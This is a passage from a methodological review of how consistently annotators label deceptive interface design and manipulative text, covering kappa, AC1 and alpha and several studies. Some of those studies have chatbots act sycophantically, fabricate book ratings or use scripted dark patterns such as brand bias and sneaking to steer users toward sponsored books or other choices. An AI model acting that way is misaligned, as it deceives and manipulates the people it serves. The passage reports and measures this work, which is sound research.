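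Kappa breaks down when one annotator gives every item the same label. Observed and expected agreement are then equal, so kappa is exactly 0 however often the other annotator chooses that label, unless the other always does too. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which collects reports of AI harms from social media, has kappa values of 0.000 for this reason. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) gives a kappa of 0.00 for an attribute on which two raters agreed on all 14 models. That zero can only be a placeholder, because kappa under perfect agreement is 1 if the labels vary and undefined (0 ÷ 0) if they don't.

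AC1 is the usual remedy when kappa understates agreement. Gwet's own *Constructing Agreement Coefficients* describes it as "paradox-resistant". But AC1 can overstate agreement. In *Multi-Label Agreement*, Menzner and Leidner (2026) simulated annotators who ignore the material and answer at random. When these annotators said yes 80% of the time, Fleiss-type kappa stayed near 0, while AC1 averaged 0.53.

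Lubos, Felfernig and colleagues (2026), in *Usability Analysis of Configurator User Interfaces with Multimodal Large Language Models*, had a model look for usability problems in recordings of 16 online product configurators. Three reviewers then judged whether each problem, and each suggested fix, was plausible. For the fixes, observed agreement was 0.842, Fleiss' kappa −0.007 and AC1 0.813, which Lubos and colleagues call almost perfect agreement. Those figures imply that the reviewers answered "plausible" about 91% of the time, and reviewers who gave that answer at random at the same rate would also have scored an AC1 of 0.81.

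That could have happened even with careful reviewers if nearly all the fixes were sound, since there would have been little to tell apart. A sample with more bad fixes would have shown whether the reviewers were careless. Similarly, a reliability test for generated interfaces needs enough clean artifacts as well as deceptive ones. The coefficient then describes that sample, so researchers have to estimate prevalence separately.

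### Sycophancy in a study of co-writing

*Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* (Li, Qu and Chang, 2026) studied dark patterns in creative writing with a language model. The researchers ran 24 sessions with Gemini 3 Flash, combining four literary forms with six themes, and used scripted remarks to provoke five behaviours. To test for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise, the user proposed brushing their teeth with soda and asked whether this was creative. The three researchers agreed on criteria and then rated every output independently.

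Sycophancy was present in 22 of the 24 outputs (91.7%) by majority vote, but its Fleiss' kappa was only 0.111. Tone policing, in which the model softens strong or negative language, appeared in 5 outputs and had a kappa of 0.630. The other three behaviours had kappas between 0.365 and 0.446. The paper offers two explanations for sycophancy's low kappa: the lopsided labels raised the agreement expected by chance, and the raters disagreed about how much agreeableness is "excessive".

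These explanations have different remedies, and the published coefficients don't show which one is right, because the study gives no percent agreement. A kappa of 0.111 and 22 majority votes fit exactly two sets of counts. The raters split either on 7 outputs, with 81% pairwise agreement, or on 12, with 67%. The figures for tone policing fit only one set of counts, with 5 splits and 86% pairwise agreement.

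If the first set is right, the raters agreed on sycophancy almost as often as on tone policing, and most of the gap in kappa comes from prevalence. If the second is right, chance agreement is 62.5% for both behaviours, and the whole gap comes from raters disagreeing about what sycophancy is. With one more number, readers could have known whether to collect a better sample or rewrite the definition.

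Percentage agreement can also be high while kappa is low when a program does the labelling. In *DarkBench* (2025), a test of chatbots for manipulative behaviour, one LLM judge agreed with human labels on 89% of the sycophancy cases, but the kappa was 0.27.

### Artifacts with several labels

A dialog can have a false hierarchy and emotional manipulation at the same time, so an annotator's answer is often a set of labels. Treating two sets as simply equal or different is harsh, because annotators who share two labels out of three would count as being in complete disagreement. Alpha accepts any measure of distance that gives identical answers a distance of zero, and a common choice is the Jaccard distance:

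d = 1 − (labels in both sets ÷ labels in either set)

Suppose that two annotators label four dialogs:

| Dialog | First annotator | Second annotator | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false hierarchy, emotional manipulation | false hierarchy | 0.5 |
| 2 | false hierarchy | false hierarchy | 0 |
| 3 | none | none | 0 |
| 4 | emotional manipulation | none | 1 |

The average distance within dialogs, Dₒ, is 1.5 ÷ 4 = 0.375. Dₑ is the average distance over all 28 pairs of the eight label sets. Those distances add up to 20, so Dₑ is 20 ÷ 28 = 0.714, and alpha is 1 − 0.375 ÷ 0.714 = 0.475.

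Both annotators found nothing in dialog 3, and the Jaccard formula gives 0 ÷ 0 for two empty sets. Alpha's distance function must give identical answers a distance of 0, so dialog 3 counts as agreement. If a researcher drops it instead, alpha falls to 0.25. An empty set and a non-empty one share no labels, so their distance is 1. An empty set should be used only when the annotator looked and found nothing. If the annotator skipped the dialog, the label is missing and should be left out of the calculation.

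Another option is the Hamming distance, which counts the labels across the whole taxonomy on which two annotators differ. Patterns that both leave unticked count as agreement, so a long list can look reliable just because it is long. Menzner and Leidner illustrate this with four news sentences that three annotators labelled for 31 types of bias. Nobody used 20 of the types. Observed agreement was 0.914 and AC1 was 0.903, but removing the unused types lowered AC1 to 0.646. The version with a kappa-style chance correction was 0.232 either way. A taxonomy of 68 deceptive designs, most of them absent from any given page, would be prone to the same inflation.

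The choice of distance can affect alpha more than the annotators do. In one experiment that Artstein and Poesio describe, people marked the stretch of dialogue that a word such as "that" referred to. Alpha was 0.45 with Jaccard distance, 0.998 when the distance was based on where the passage began in the dialogue, and 0.122 when it was based on how far the passage's end lay from the word. Braylan, Alonso and Lease point out in *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (2022) that alpha also compares one average with another, so data sets with quite different patterns of disagreement can get the same value.

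### Averages over categories and over decisions

Studies with many categories usually report agreement across them as one number. A macro average is the unweighted mean of the coefficients for each category. A micro average is a single coefficient computed from all the individual decisions pooled together, so common categories dominate it.

Two annotators check 100 hypothetical dialogs for two patterns. For the first pattern, they agree on 48 yes and 48 no and disagree on 4, with each saying yes to 2 of the 4. This gives a kappa of 0.92. The second pattern is rare. They agree on 1 yes and 95 no, and the 4 disagreements split the same way, which gives a kappa of 0.31. The macro average is 0.62. Pooling the 200 decisions gives 0.90, partly because the annotators get credit for both knowing that one pattern is common and the other rare.

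In *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026), two annotators marked persuasive techniques in 53 chatbot replies, with a macro-averaged kappa of 0.597 and a micro-averaged kappa of 0.847. On 65 Reddit comments the two averages were almost equal, at 0.906 and 0.912. The micro average barely reflects rare techniques, which may be the ones that matter in a benchmark. The macro average gives them more weight but is unstable, since in 53 replies the kappa for a rare technique may depend on one or two cases. Publishing kappa for each category avoids having to choose between the averages.

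### Agreement that is not independent

Poungpeth and colleagues report those values after describing how the annotators worked independently, then met and resolved their disagreements "through iterative discussion". It isn't clear which stage the values come from, but kappa would be 1 if the annotators had resolved every disagreement before it was calculated.

Agreement should be measured before annotators discuss their labels, because labels settled in discussion reflect who argued best or gave in first, as well as what the codebook says. Artstein and Poesio, following Krippendorff, say that such data cannot be used to measure reproducibility. *Move Fast and Mend Things* correctly measured agreement before its two annotators resolved their differences to produce reference labels.

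Discussion is a good way to improve a codebook like the one Chen and colleagues refined for their shop audit, but a fair test of the revised codebook uses new artifacts and preferably new annotators. Li, Qu and Chang rated independently after agreeing on criteria, but they knew what they were looking for because it was their own study. Outside annotators given the same written definitions might agree less.

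### When annotators report only what they find

In some audits, annotators explore a product and write down any deceptive design they notice. MohajerAnsari, Aideyan and colleagues (2026), in *User Perceptions of Deceptive In-Vehicle Infotainment User Interfaces*, had 26 people search simulated car dashboards from four manufacturers. The annotators chose which dashboards to examine, and 18 looked at Honda's but only 2 at Polestar's. They recorded 65 observations of 17 types, though five of the 26 found nothing.

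The researchers rightly say that a single agreement coefficient "is not well defined" for such data. An annotator who did not report a pre-ticked box may have judged it acceptable or may never have opened the menu it was in. There is also no count of the elements that no annotator reported. Suppose two annotators report ten patterns each, six of them the same. These same reports give 76% agreement and a kappa of 0.43 if the product has 20 other elements they could have reported, but 99.6% agreement and a kappa of 0.60 if it has 2,000.

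MohajerAnsari and colleagues instead report discovery convergence, the share of people examining a dashboard who noticed a given pattern. This measures how easy a pattern is to find, which helps researchers decide how many searchers to employ. To measure agreement as well, researchers could merge the searchers' findings into one list, add some elements that nobody reported, and have new annotators label every entry.

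### How high is high enough?

The best-known scale comes from Landis and Koch, who in 1977 called kappa values up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and higher values almost perfect. According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, they acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary but recommended them as a guide. Researchers took a stricter rule from Krippendorff, that 0.8 is good and 0.67 to 0.8 allows tentative conclusions, and he later called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard". The tone-policing result of 0.630 is therefore substantial on Landis and Koch's scale but too low for even tentative conclusions under Krippendorff's rule.

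Both scales ignore prevalence, so the two annotators who disagreed on 10 of 100 dialogs had substantial agreement in the first case and moderate agreement in the second. The labels also don't carry over to other coefficients. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying the Landis and Koch terms to AC1, which Lubos and colleagues did. Menzner and Leidner object to any universal verbal cut-off for multi-label data.

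Artstein and Poesio found in their own work that only agreement values above 0.8 gave annotations of reasonable quality, but they doubt that one cut-off suits every purpose. Their doubt seems right for deceptive design too. A regulator accusing a company needs more agreement on that company's screen than a researcher needs to tell whether one model's rate is roughly double another's. For the researcher, random disagreement distorts the comparison less than disagreement concentrated on one model's style of page.

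### What a paper should report

The most useful thing to publish is every annotator's label for every artifact, recorded before any discussion. Readers can then calculate whichever agreement coefficient they prefer. If that is impossible, a study with two annotators and yes/no labels needs to report only four counts for each pattern: both said yes, both said no, only the first said yes, and only the second said yes. A study with more annotators can report how many artifacts received zero yes votes, one, two and so on for each pattern.

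The paper should also name its main agreement coefficient, chosen before anyone saw the results, and report it for each pattern with percent agreement and prevalence. For label sets, it should state the distance function used to compare them, how empty sets were treated, and whether annotators had to consider the whole taxonomy. It should report the number of annotators, how the researchers chose and trained them, whether they worked independently, and whether the codebook changed during the study.

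Each coefficient needs a confidence interval. For the lopsided example with 100 dialogs, the standard large-sample formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.16 to 0.73 around the kappa of 0.44, so the agreement could be anything from slight to substantial. The balanced example has a much narrower interval, about 0.68 to 0.92. With three or more annotators, researchers should check which variance formula their software uses. Gwet's *Large Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* showed that the one in widely used packages, including SPSS, is invalid for calculating confidence intervals. Recalculating the coefficient on many random resamples of the artifacts is a simple alternative.

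## How consistently do people label deceptive design in interfaces?

Two people labelling the same websites for deceptive design often agree only moderately at first, and agree more after discussing their differences. Few studies have measured this well. Most of the annotators were researchers labelling material for their own projects, and two of the best-known agreement figures come from a small sample, with one person then labelling the rest.

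### Cookie notices and data requests

In *Circumvention by design* (2020), Soe, Nordberg and colleagues collected cookie notices from 300 news sites and magazines in English or a Scandinavian language. Two researchers independently answered yes or no to whether each notice used each of the five strategies Gray and colleagues described in 2018. They had only the published descriptions to guide them and could explain their answers in a comment field. They agreed 67% of the time.

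That agreement is low for yes/no questions. If the figure is plain percent agreement, Fleiss' kappa is at most 0.34, because the chance agreement in its formula never falls below 50%.

Soe and colleagues read the reviewers' comments to find out why their labels differed. Sometimes one reviewer had called a problem obstruction and the other had called it interface interference, and both had good arguments. Some reviewers also paid more attention to visual design and others to wording and usability, so each missed problems that the other caught. The researchers concluded that their reviewers did not necessarily disagree about what a dark pattern is, and they found only three sites whose notice had none. A benchmark that reports only the share of artifacts with at least one pattern would hide the reviewers' frequent disagreement over categories, but that disagreement would still affect rates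 reported by category.

*On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand, 2026) uses human labels to test an AI agent that audits websites. It studies the steps a Californian must take to see what a data broker, a company that trades in personal information, holds about them. One person worked through the sites of 100 brokers, recording the screen and commenting aloud, and stopped just before submitting each request. Two annotators then labelled the recordings using Gray and colleagues' 2024 ontology.

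Cohen's kappa was 0.519 on the first 20 sites. The annotators discussed their disagreements, clarified the borderline cases and independently labelled 20 more sites, where kappa rose to 0.737. One annotator then labelled the remaining 60 sites alone.

The rise is encouraging, but 20 sites is a small batch, and the second batch may have been easier to label. Both annotators also worked from the same person's recording and notes, which would have drawn their attention to the same problems. They would probably have agreed less if each had explored the sites independently.

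### Shops and apps

*Dark Patterns at Scale* reports a kappa of 0.74, which the researchers calculated before they defined the paper's 15 types. One researcher first scanned 10,277 groups of similar text from shopping sites and kept 1,768 for a closer look. Two researchers examined 200 of those, checked the screenshots and live websites, and recorded any dark patterns they saw. The kappa measures agreement on what they recorded. They resolved their differences, one of them examined the other 1,568 groups, and the team then sorted the findings into types. The kappa is therefore evidence that two colleagues who had prepared with the same literature mostly agreed on which shop text was a dark pattern, but not that they would agree on whether a given message is a "limited-time message" or a "high-demand message".

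Mansur, Salma and colleagues (2023), in *AidUI*, made labelling easier by choosing patterns that are easy to see. Their detector works from screenshots, so they kept ten patterns from a merged list of 27, all with clear visual or textual cues on a single screen, such as countdown timers and low-stock messages. Three of the researchers discussed two or three examples of each pattern and wrote labelling guidelines. Two of them then independently labelled 501 screenshots over three rounds, and their agreement was above 80% in the last round.

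It is unclear what the 80% measures. The final data set has 301 instances, so if every screenshot needed ten yes/no answers, only about 6% of the 5,010 answers would be yes. Two people answering at random at that rate would agree 89% of the time. Since 80% is lower than that, it is presumably a stricter measure, perhaps the share of screenshots with identical labels. It therefore can't be compared directly with the 67% for cookie notices.

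*UI Dark Patterns and Where to Find Them* (Di Geronimo, Braz and colleagues, 2020) gives no basis for computing an agreement coefficient because its annotators always worked together. The team recorded ten minutes of use for each of 240 popular Android apps, and two researchers watched the recordings together. For the first 40 apps, they took their disagreements to a third colleague and decided by majority vote. They kept working as a pair on the other 200 because they had noticed that even experts overlook dark patterns, especially in video.

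Di Geronimo and colleagues found at least one deceptive pattern in 95% of the apps they examined, and more than seven per app on average. They counted any interface that seemed to benefit the app rather than the user. A request for location access that highlights "accept" counts, even if the designers only wanted to speed things up. Such a broad rule should help annotators agree, but it also raises the measured prevalence.

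### Searching a whole product

In Rauh and colleagues' evaluation of companion apps, each annotator filled in a template of yes/no questions, such as whether an element makes an obviously false statement or leaves out a choice that users should have. Annotators who answered yes generally had to give details, such as which choice was missing. The two annotators for each app then met to match up their entries and record any fundamental disagreements.

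Paired annotators still disagreed on only 4 of 87 entries about hidden or distorted information and 8 of 100 about how the app presented choices. They disagreed on 11 of 89 entries (12%) for an open question about anything the template had not covered, twice the study's average rate. Annotators sometimes used that question to record designs they were unsure about.

These rates are higher than the 67% for cookie notices, but they measure how often pairs of annotators agreed after talking. If one annotator missed a pattern and accepted it when the other pointed it out, the entry counts as agreed. The rates are therefore little help in judging whether two people searching an app separately would find the same patterns.

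The study of car dashboards by MohajerAnsari and colleagues shows how much annotators' findings can vary. Its 26 annotators had backgrounds in fields such as interface research and privacy, and their training covered the difference between dark patterns and careless design. They worked without a fixed codebook, a set route through the menus or a time limit. Of the 18 who examined Honda's dashboard, nine reported forced consent, a screen that offers no way to decline. Five of the 18 reported a preselected option, as did five of the 11 who examined Volvo's dashboard. Seven of the 17 types in the study were each reported only once.

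Annotators also used different names for what they found. A specialist on the research team compared each report with existing taxonomies and assigned a label where the annotator had used plain language. The final 17 types therefore depend a good deal on how one person classified the reports.

### The studies compared

| Study | Taxonomy | Unit | Annotators | Agreement | Discussion before the figure? |
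|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soe and colleagues | Gray's five strategies (2018) | Cookie notice | 2 per notice | 67% | No, written descriptions only |
| *Dark Patterns at Scale* | None yet; types came later | Text segment, with its website | 2 for 200 text groups, 1 for 1,568 | Kappa 0.74 | Yes, of examples from the literature |
| Di Geronimo and colleagues | Gray's strategies and subtypes (2018), adapted | Recording of an app | 2 working together | None possible | Throughout |
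| Mansur and colleagues | Ten patterns from a merged list | Screenshot | 2 | Above 80% in the last of three rounds | Yes |
| Sun and colleagues | Gray's ontology (2024) | Whole request process | 2 for 40 sites, 1 for 60 | Kappa 0.519, then 0.737 | Shared reading first, discussion between batches |
| Rauh and colleagues | Own template | Element in a recorded app | 2 per app | 23 of 276 dark-pattern entries disputed | Yes, of the labels themselves |
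| MohajerAnsari and colleagues | Brignull and Gray (2018), applied afterwards | Whatever the annotator reported | 26, each choosing which dashboards to examine | No single coefficient | Training, but no discussion of labels |

The study with the lowest agreement used broad categories and had no preparatory discussion. We can't tell from the table whether either feature explains the low figure, because the studies differ in so many other ways. None of them tested the effect of the taxonomy directly by giving the same interfaces to two groups of annotators with different taxonomies.

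In *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites* (2026), two coders checked the privacy policies of 91 sites for plain facts, such as whether the policy mentions how long the company keeps personal data. Their kappa for the four questions combined was 0.71, and agreement rose as they met and discussed definitions. Agreement was at least as high in the best of the dark-pattern studies, even though "is this manipulative?" sounds like a much less factual question. By that comparison, a kappa in the low 0.70s is respectable for labeling dark patterns, though it falls short of the 0.8 that Krippendorff considered good.

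### What people notice without training

Unlike annotators, most users don't know what to look for. *I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it* (Bongard-Blanchy et al., 2021) tested 406 people in the UK, a sample representative in age, gender and ethnic origin. Participants saw ten interfaces, nine of which contained dark patterns, for 10 to 40 seconds each. They then had to describe any element that might influence their behaviour and explain why the service would use it.

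| Interface | Identified correctly | Identified partly |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel offer with high-demand and limited-time messages | 84% | 11% |
| Pop-up with a shaming decline link | 71% | 2% |
| Shoe shop with hidden information and a false hierarchy | 54% | 4% |
| Face-recognition setting that stresses the benefits | 53% | 19% |
| Video that plays the next episode automatically | 49% | 11% |
| Flight booking with a trick question and a preselected option | 40% | 9% |
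| Privacy settings with preselected tracking | 38% | 11% |
| Account page with hidden information and a trick question | 16% | 20% |
| File-sharing site with bundled and forced consent | 14% | 36% |

In all, 59% of participants identified the patterns in at least five of the nine interfaces. People under 40 did better than those over 55, and people with no education beyond high school did worse than those with a bachelor's degree or vocational training.

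These rates probably overstate how much people notice in daily life, because the researchers told participants to look for influence. The scores also counted only correct detections, so someone suspicious of everything could have scored well. Each interface is a single example, so 14% is the rate for one file-sharing page, not for forced consent in general.

The researchers had identified one main deceptive pattern in each interface, but when participants pointed out other plausible ones, the researchers added these to the list of correct answers. Benchmark builders should do the same, because lay people found patterns that the experts' labels had left out.

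MohajerAnsari and colleagues had 49 people rate clips of car dashboards and online shops on eleven scales, such as fairness and trust, before and after a short tutorial on dark patterns. Before the tutorial, people rated the dashboards more favourably than the shops on ten of the scales. Most of that advantage disappeared afterward. Training therefore changes people's judgements, and two annotators who took the same tutorial may agree partly because they learned to be suspicious of the same things.

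### Which patterns divide people?

People recognise a pattern most easily when the evidence is a message they can read, such as "Only 2 rooms left" or "No thanks, I like wearing lame clothes". Patterns that depend on something missing are harder to recognise, because the viewer has to know what should have been there. Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues found that many participants saw nothing wrong with a face-recognition setting because they didn't know the risks it left out. Preselected options and forced consent are visible, but the researchers suspect that people have grown used to them.

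Trained annotators also have trouble choosing between neighbouring categories. In the cookie study, Soe and colleagues' own examples of two strategies are hard to tell apart. Their typical example of obstruction is a notice that hides the option to refuse on a separate page, behind text such as "find out more". Their clearest example of interface interference is a notice that shows the option to refuse only after a click on "learn more". They also say that sneaking is difficult to separate from obstruction. A reviewer sorting such notices into these three strategies would have to guess which convention to follow.

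Narrower categories don't remove this problem. Sun and colleagues describe a privacy policy that invites requests "via email or webform" but gives no email address, and the only working form is behind a link labelled "Do Not Sell My Personal Information". The missing address seems to be "conflicting information" if it appears nowhere on the site and "hidden information" if it appears elsewhere in the document, though the paper's wording could also mean the reverse. The misleading link is "information without context" or "feedforward ambiguity", depending on whether the form explains that it also handles other requests. Annotators have to search the whole site before choosing a label, and those who search less thoroughly may choose a different one.

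People disagree about some designs because manipulation is a matter of degree. Rauh and colleagues found that most disagreements about how apps present choices were over when a technique for keeping users or earning money becomes manipulative. Pairs also disagreed about in-app adverts, rewards for inviting friends and features that unlock at higher levels. Everyone could see these designs, so looking more closely would not have settled the disagreements.

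Other labeling decisions depend on whether a burden is necessary. A data broker that asks for proof of identity may be protecting people's data from impostors or discouraging people from requesting their data. To decide which, an annotator would need to know how sensitive the data is and how well weaker checks would work, and a recording of the request form doesn't show either.

### Calibration rounds

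Researchers usually try to improve agreement through calibration rounds, in which annotators label a batch, compare results, revise the rules and label another batch. Agreement on data brokers rose from 0.519 to 0.737 this way. Annotators for AidUI and for privacy policies also improved their consistency or checked it over successive rounds.

Calibration helps annotators settle on conventions, but it can also make them agree for reasons that other people wouldn't share. If two annotators decide between themselves that every "learn more" link is obstruction, their kappa will rise even if they never write the decision down. None of the studies above tested the revised rules on new annotators.

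A bigger weakness is that one person may do most of the labelling after calibration. One annotator alone labelled 60% of the data-broker sites, and one researcher examined 89% of the text groups in *Dark Patterns at Scale* that had survived the first scan. The published kappa describes an earlier sample that two people labelled, so no one would know if a single annotator later got tired or slowly became stricter. A second person could check for this with little extra work by labelling a random tenth of the remaining material, spread over the whole period.

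### Expectation first, then harm

Sun and colleagues gave their annotators a two-step test. Annotators first judged whether the interface violated a reasonable expectation of clarity and simplicity, for instance by demanding seemingly unnecessary steps. If it did, they identified the harm mechanism, the main way the design hindered the user, and chose the category from that. They could assign several categories if they found several distinct mechanisms. For every label, they recorded where in the process the problem occurred, the exact text or element, and their reasons for both steps of the test.

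This approach addresses the problem in the cookie study by separating the question of whether anything is wrong from the question of what to call it, so researchers can see which question people disagree about. The written evidence also makes it easy to check whether two annotators who chose different labels were looking at the same element.

It is unclear how much the test improves agreement, because there was no comparison group working without it. The annotators already used it on the first 20 sites, where kappa was 0.519, so the later gain came with discussion and not from introducing the test. The word "reasonable" also leaves much of the same room for interpretation that "manipulative" did. Annotators with different ideas of how many steps a request should take will still disagree, though about something specific.

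### Measuring the interface

In *A Systematic Approach for A Reliable Detection of Deceptive Design Patterns*, Kocyigit, Rossi and Lenzini (2024) aim to replace as much judgement as possible with measurement. They define a feature as a metric applied to an element, such as the size of the "accept all" button or the number of clicks it takes to refuse. Rules then combine the features. For example, a cookie banner is asymmetric if accepting and refusing take different numbers of clicks or the two buttons differ in size. In their worked example, accepting takes one click and refusing takes three.

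Their own attempt to agree shows why they wanted such rules. Three experts judged which of 43 narrow patterns from the 2024 ontology could occur in a cookie banner. They agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of about 0.93, and selected 17. They then decided whether each general characteristic from Mathur and colleagues' work, such as "covert" or "restrictive", was required, optional or not required for each of the 17. All three gave the same answer in only 53 of 119 cases (45%), which rose to 89 (75%) after ten hours of discussion.

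Kocyigit and colleagues blame the breadth of the definitions. The experts had a lively debate about "covert", which refers to hiding the "influence mechanism", because they weren't sure whether that mechanism was the designer's strategy or its effect on the user. They were judging patterns in the abstract, and particular screens may be easier to judge. Still, the result weakens the case for using the characteristics as a second set of labels, at least until someone writes a usable rule for each.

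Measured features should be very reliable, since anyone who counts clicks correctly gets the same number. But the rules for identifying manipulation from these measurements need work. The click rule applies whenever the numbers of clicks needed to accept and refuse are "not equal", so it would also flag a banner that takes one click to refuse and three to accept. The size rule would flag a difference of one pixel. The researchers say that a simple difference can't automatically count as dark, and that there is no obvious threshold for how many clicks are too many. Even readability scores depend on the formula used. The researchers only demonstrated the rules on one banner, which leaves open whether annotators who use them agree more.

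Some of these rules would be very useful if they specified a direction and a threshold. For example, "Refusing takes more clicks than accepting" is close to California's rule about the length of the two paths. Measurement can also answer questions that a screenshot can't. *Dark Patterns at Scale* used a crawler to revisit sites every four hours for five days, and used the results to find fake timers and other false messages.

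Software could measure the size and contrast of the green button and the grey link in the cancellation dialog from the first section, and confirm that there is no close control, but it couldn't determine whether the warning about the discount is fair. A sensible codebook would use measurements where they work and human judgement for the rest, with separate agreement figures for each.

### Error or a real difference of judgement?

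Suppose one annotator marks the missing close control in the cancellation dialog as a barrier and the other doesn't. The second annotator might not have noticed it, might have counted it under the false hierarchy because it makes the grey link the only way out, or might think that a dialog with a working "continue to cancel" link doesn't need a close control. The data would contain the same yes and no in all three cases.

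Among the reasons annotators disagree, only oversight is clearly an error, and the evidence suggests that it is common. Reviewers of cookie notices and experts watching app recordings missed deceptive designs that their colleagues saw, and some trained annotators in the car study found none. More annotators would help, as long as someone checks what they find. Which category the close control belongs in is a matter of convention, and neither answer is more correct until a codebook specifies one.

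The view that the dialog doesn't need a close control reflects a real difference of judgement, and such differences can persist even when people are fully informed. In Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues' survey, the researchers explained each pattern to participants afterwards and asked for their opinion. Participants thought automatic playback was more likely to influence them than any of the other eight designs, yet it was the only one they found acceptable on average. So an annotator who doesn't call it deceptive hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

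Sun and colleagues say that evaluations have to deal with ambiguity and shouldn't treat it as simple annotation error. But their reference labels are yes or no, settled by discussion or by one person, so a detector that gives the other defensible answer on a borderline case is marked wrong.

Having annotators label each design twice would separate most oversights from disputes. They would first label independently, then see each other's labels and evidence with names removed, and label again. Annotators who now accept a pattern they had not marked probably missed it the first time. If they still reject it, they should say whether they object to the category or to calling the design deceptive at all. Rauh and colleagues did something similar face to face, and 8% of their dark-pattern entries remained in dispute. Some annotators may have given in, though, so the real disagreement could be higher.

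## How consistently do people label manipulation in copy and other text?

Annotators often can't tell from the text alone whether copy is deceptive. They can compare a green button in a cancellation dialog with the grey link below it, but they can't check whether a shop that says "only 3 left" really has three items in stock. If two annotators both assume that such claims are false, they will agree with each other but be wrong whenever the shop is honest. Annotators may also disagree about tone, because "Are you sure you want to miss out?" may sound friendly to one reader and pushy to another.

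Annotators' agreement about manipulation in text ranges from almost perfect to barely above chance. Only a small part of the evidence comes from sales copy, and the rest comes from chatbot advice, reality television and persuasive messages between people.

### Sales talk for e-books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) is the closest match to marketing copy. In the study, 2,012 e-book readers chose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot. Software randomly designated one in five of the displayed books as "sponsored". When the search page listed sponsored books first, 22.4% of people chose one. This rose to 26.8% when a chatbot showed them first but described every book neutrally, and to 61.2% when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose them. Adding a warning and a "Sponsored" label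 lowered the last figure to 55.5%, which was not a statistically significant change.

To find out how the chatbots did this, the researchers wrote a codebook of 11 strategies, six for promoting a book and five for disparaging it. Two researchers then independently coded 75 book descriptions that they had not used to develop the codebook.

The codebook has annotators check a chatbot's claims about a book against its catalogue entry, which gives the book's rating, number of reviews, genres and original description. If the chatbot says a book is rated 4.5 stars when the catalogue says 3.6, the label is "hard fabrication". If it says critics consider the book a must-read and the catalogue neither supports nor contradicts this, the label is "embellishment". Annotators therefore don't have to guess whether a claim is true, although some claims labelled "embellishment" may be true but missing from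 the catalogue.

The same method would work for generated shop copy. A benchmark could give the model and the annotators the same brief, stating the stock level, the usual price and the end date of the sale. Annotators could then check the brief to see whether "Only 3 left" is accurate, false or unsupported.

The table lists the ten strategies that appeared in the sample. The counts in the last column are calculated from other figures the researchers published.

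| Strategy | Cohen's kappa | Descriptions both annotators marked (of 75) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive amplification (superlatives, emotional language) | 1.00 | 13 |
| Hard fabrication | 1.00 | 1 or 2 |
| Presenting sponsorship as a sign of quality | 1.00 | 1 |
| Personalization | 0.91 | 13 |
| Unfavourable comparison with another book | 0.88 | 4 |
| Social proof | 0.85 | 3 |
| Embellishment | 0.82 | 8 |
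| Active hedging (caveats and warnings) | 0.82 | 22 |
| Negative embellishment | 0.74 | 3 |
| Understated description | 0.67 | 23 |

The average kappa is 0.87, which is excellent for this field, but half of the values are based on four or fewer descriptions that both annotators marked as positive. Only one description presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. If one annotator had overlooked it, the kappa for that strategy would have been 0 instead of 1. If one annotator had missed one more case of social proof, its kappa would have dropped from 0.85 to 0.65. The eleventh strategy, fabricating something negative about a book, never occurred, so its kappa is undefined, but Salvi and colleagues list it among the strategies with perfect agreement.

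The lowest value is more informative because it comes from a common label. The published figures imply that one annotator marked 34 descriptions as understated and the other marked 24, with 23 in common. They evidently agreed on what "understated" means, but one applied the label more strictly. A codebook can fix that kind of disagreement fairly easily, for instance by requiring that an understated description contain no evaluative phrases.

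Dropping the label to raise the average would be a mistake, because understated descriptions of the other books were the second-strongest predictor of whether someone chose a sponsored one, after hedging about the others. Positive amplification, on which the annotators agreed perfectly, was not significantly associated with people's choices, probably because the chatbots used it for nearly every sponsored book. These are correlations, since the chatbots selected which strategies to use in each conversation.

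The codebook's examples of understated descriptions include "A collection of cosmic horror short stories", which is a fair summary on its own and steers the reader only when another book beside it is praised at length. A scheme that scores each sentence or product description separately could therefore miss the two strategies most closely linked to people's choices. Salvi and colleagues coded each description separately but then compared how often each strategy appeared for sponsored and other books in the same conversation.

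### Chatbot turns scripted to manipulate

Annotators can also label text whose intended manipulation is known. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) had 150 people plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation with a chatbot. At set points, the chatbot received hidden instructions to use one of five dark patterns from DarkBench. For brand bias, for example, it had to describe one option warmly in two or three sentences and the other in one plain sentence.

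The two lead authors then checked a random sample of 150 chatbot turns, 51 of them scripted to manipulate and 99 neutral. They worked independently, saw only each turn and the user's message before it, and did not know which turns were scripted to manipulate. Each found a dark pattern in 45 of those 51 turns, but they both found one in only 40. Their kappa for whether a pattern was present was 0.78.

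That kappa depends heavily on the neutral turns. The two coders both marked the same 96 turns as clean. Of the 54 turns that at least one of them flagged, they agreed on 40, or 74%. Each flagged two of the neutral turns, and the published totals imply that they chose different ones. For a benchmark that labels individual pieces of text as manipulative, the 74% is the more relevant figure.

Agreement with the script varied by pattern. Both coders gave the intended label to all 12 turns of harmful generation, such as advice to include client names in a presentation. For sneaking, where the chatbot introduces a topic the user never raised as though it followed naturally, one coder matched the script on five of eight turns and the other on seven. The coders may have found sneaking harder because they could see only one earlier message when judging what the user had raised. The chatbot also wrote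 its own wording and may not have followed the instruction, so a mismatch with the script is not necessarily the coder's error.

These conditions also made agreement easier. The patterns were deliberately exaggerated, and the coders ran the project, so they knew what sort of flattery or invented memory to expect. Coders who had never seen the instructions would probably agree less when labeling unscripted manipulation.

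### Dialogue and advice

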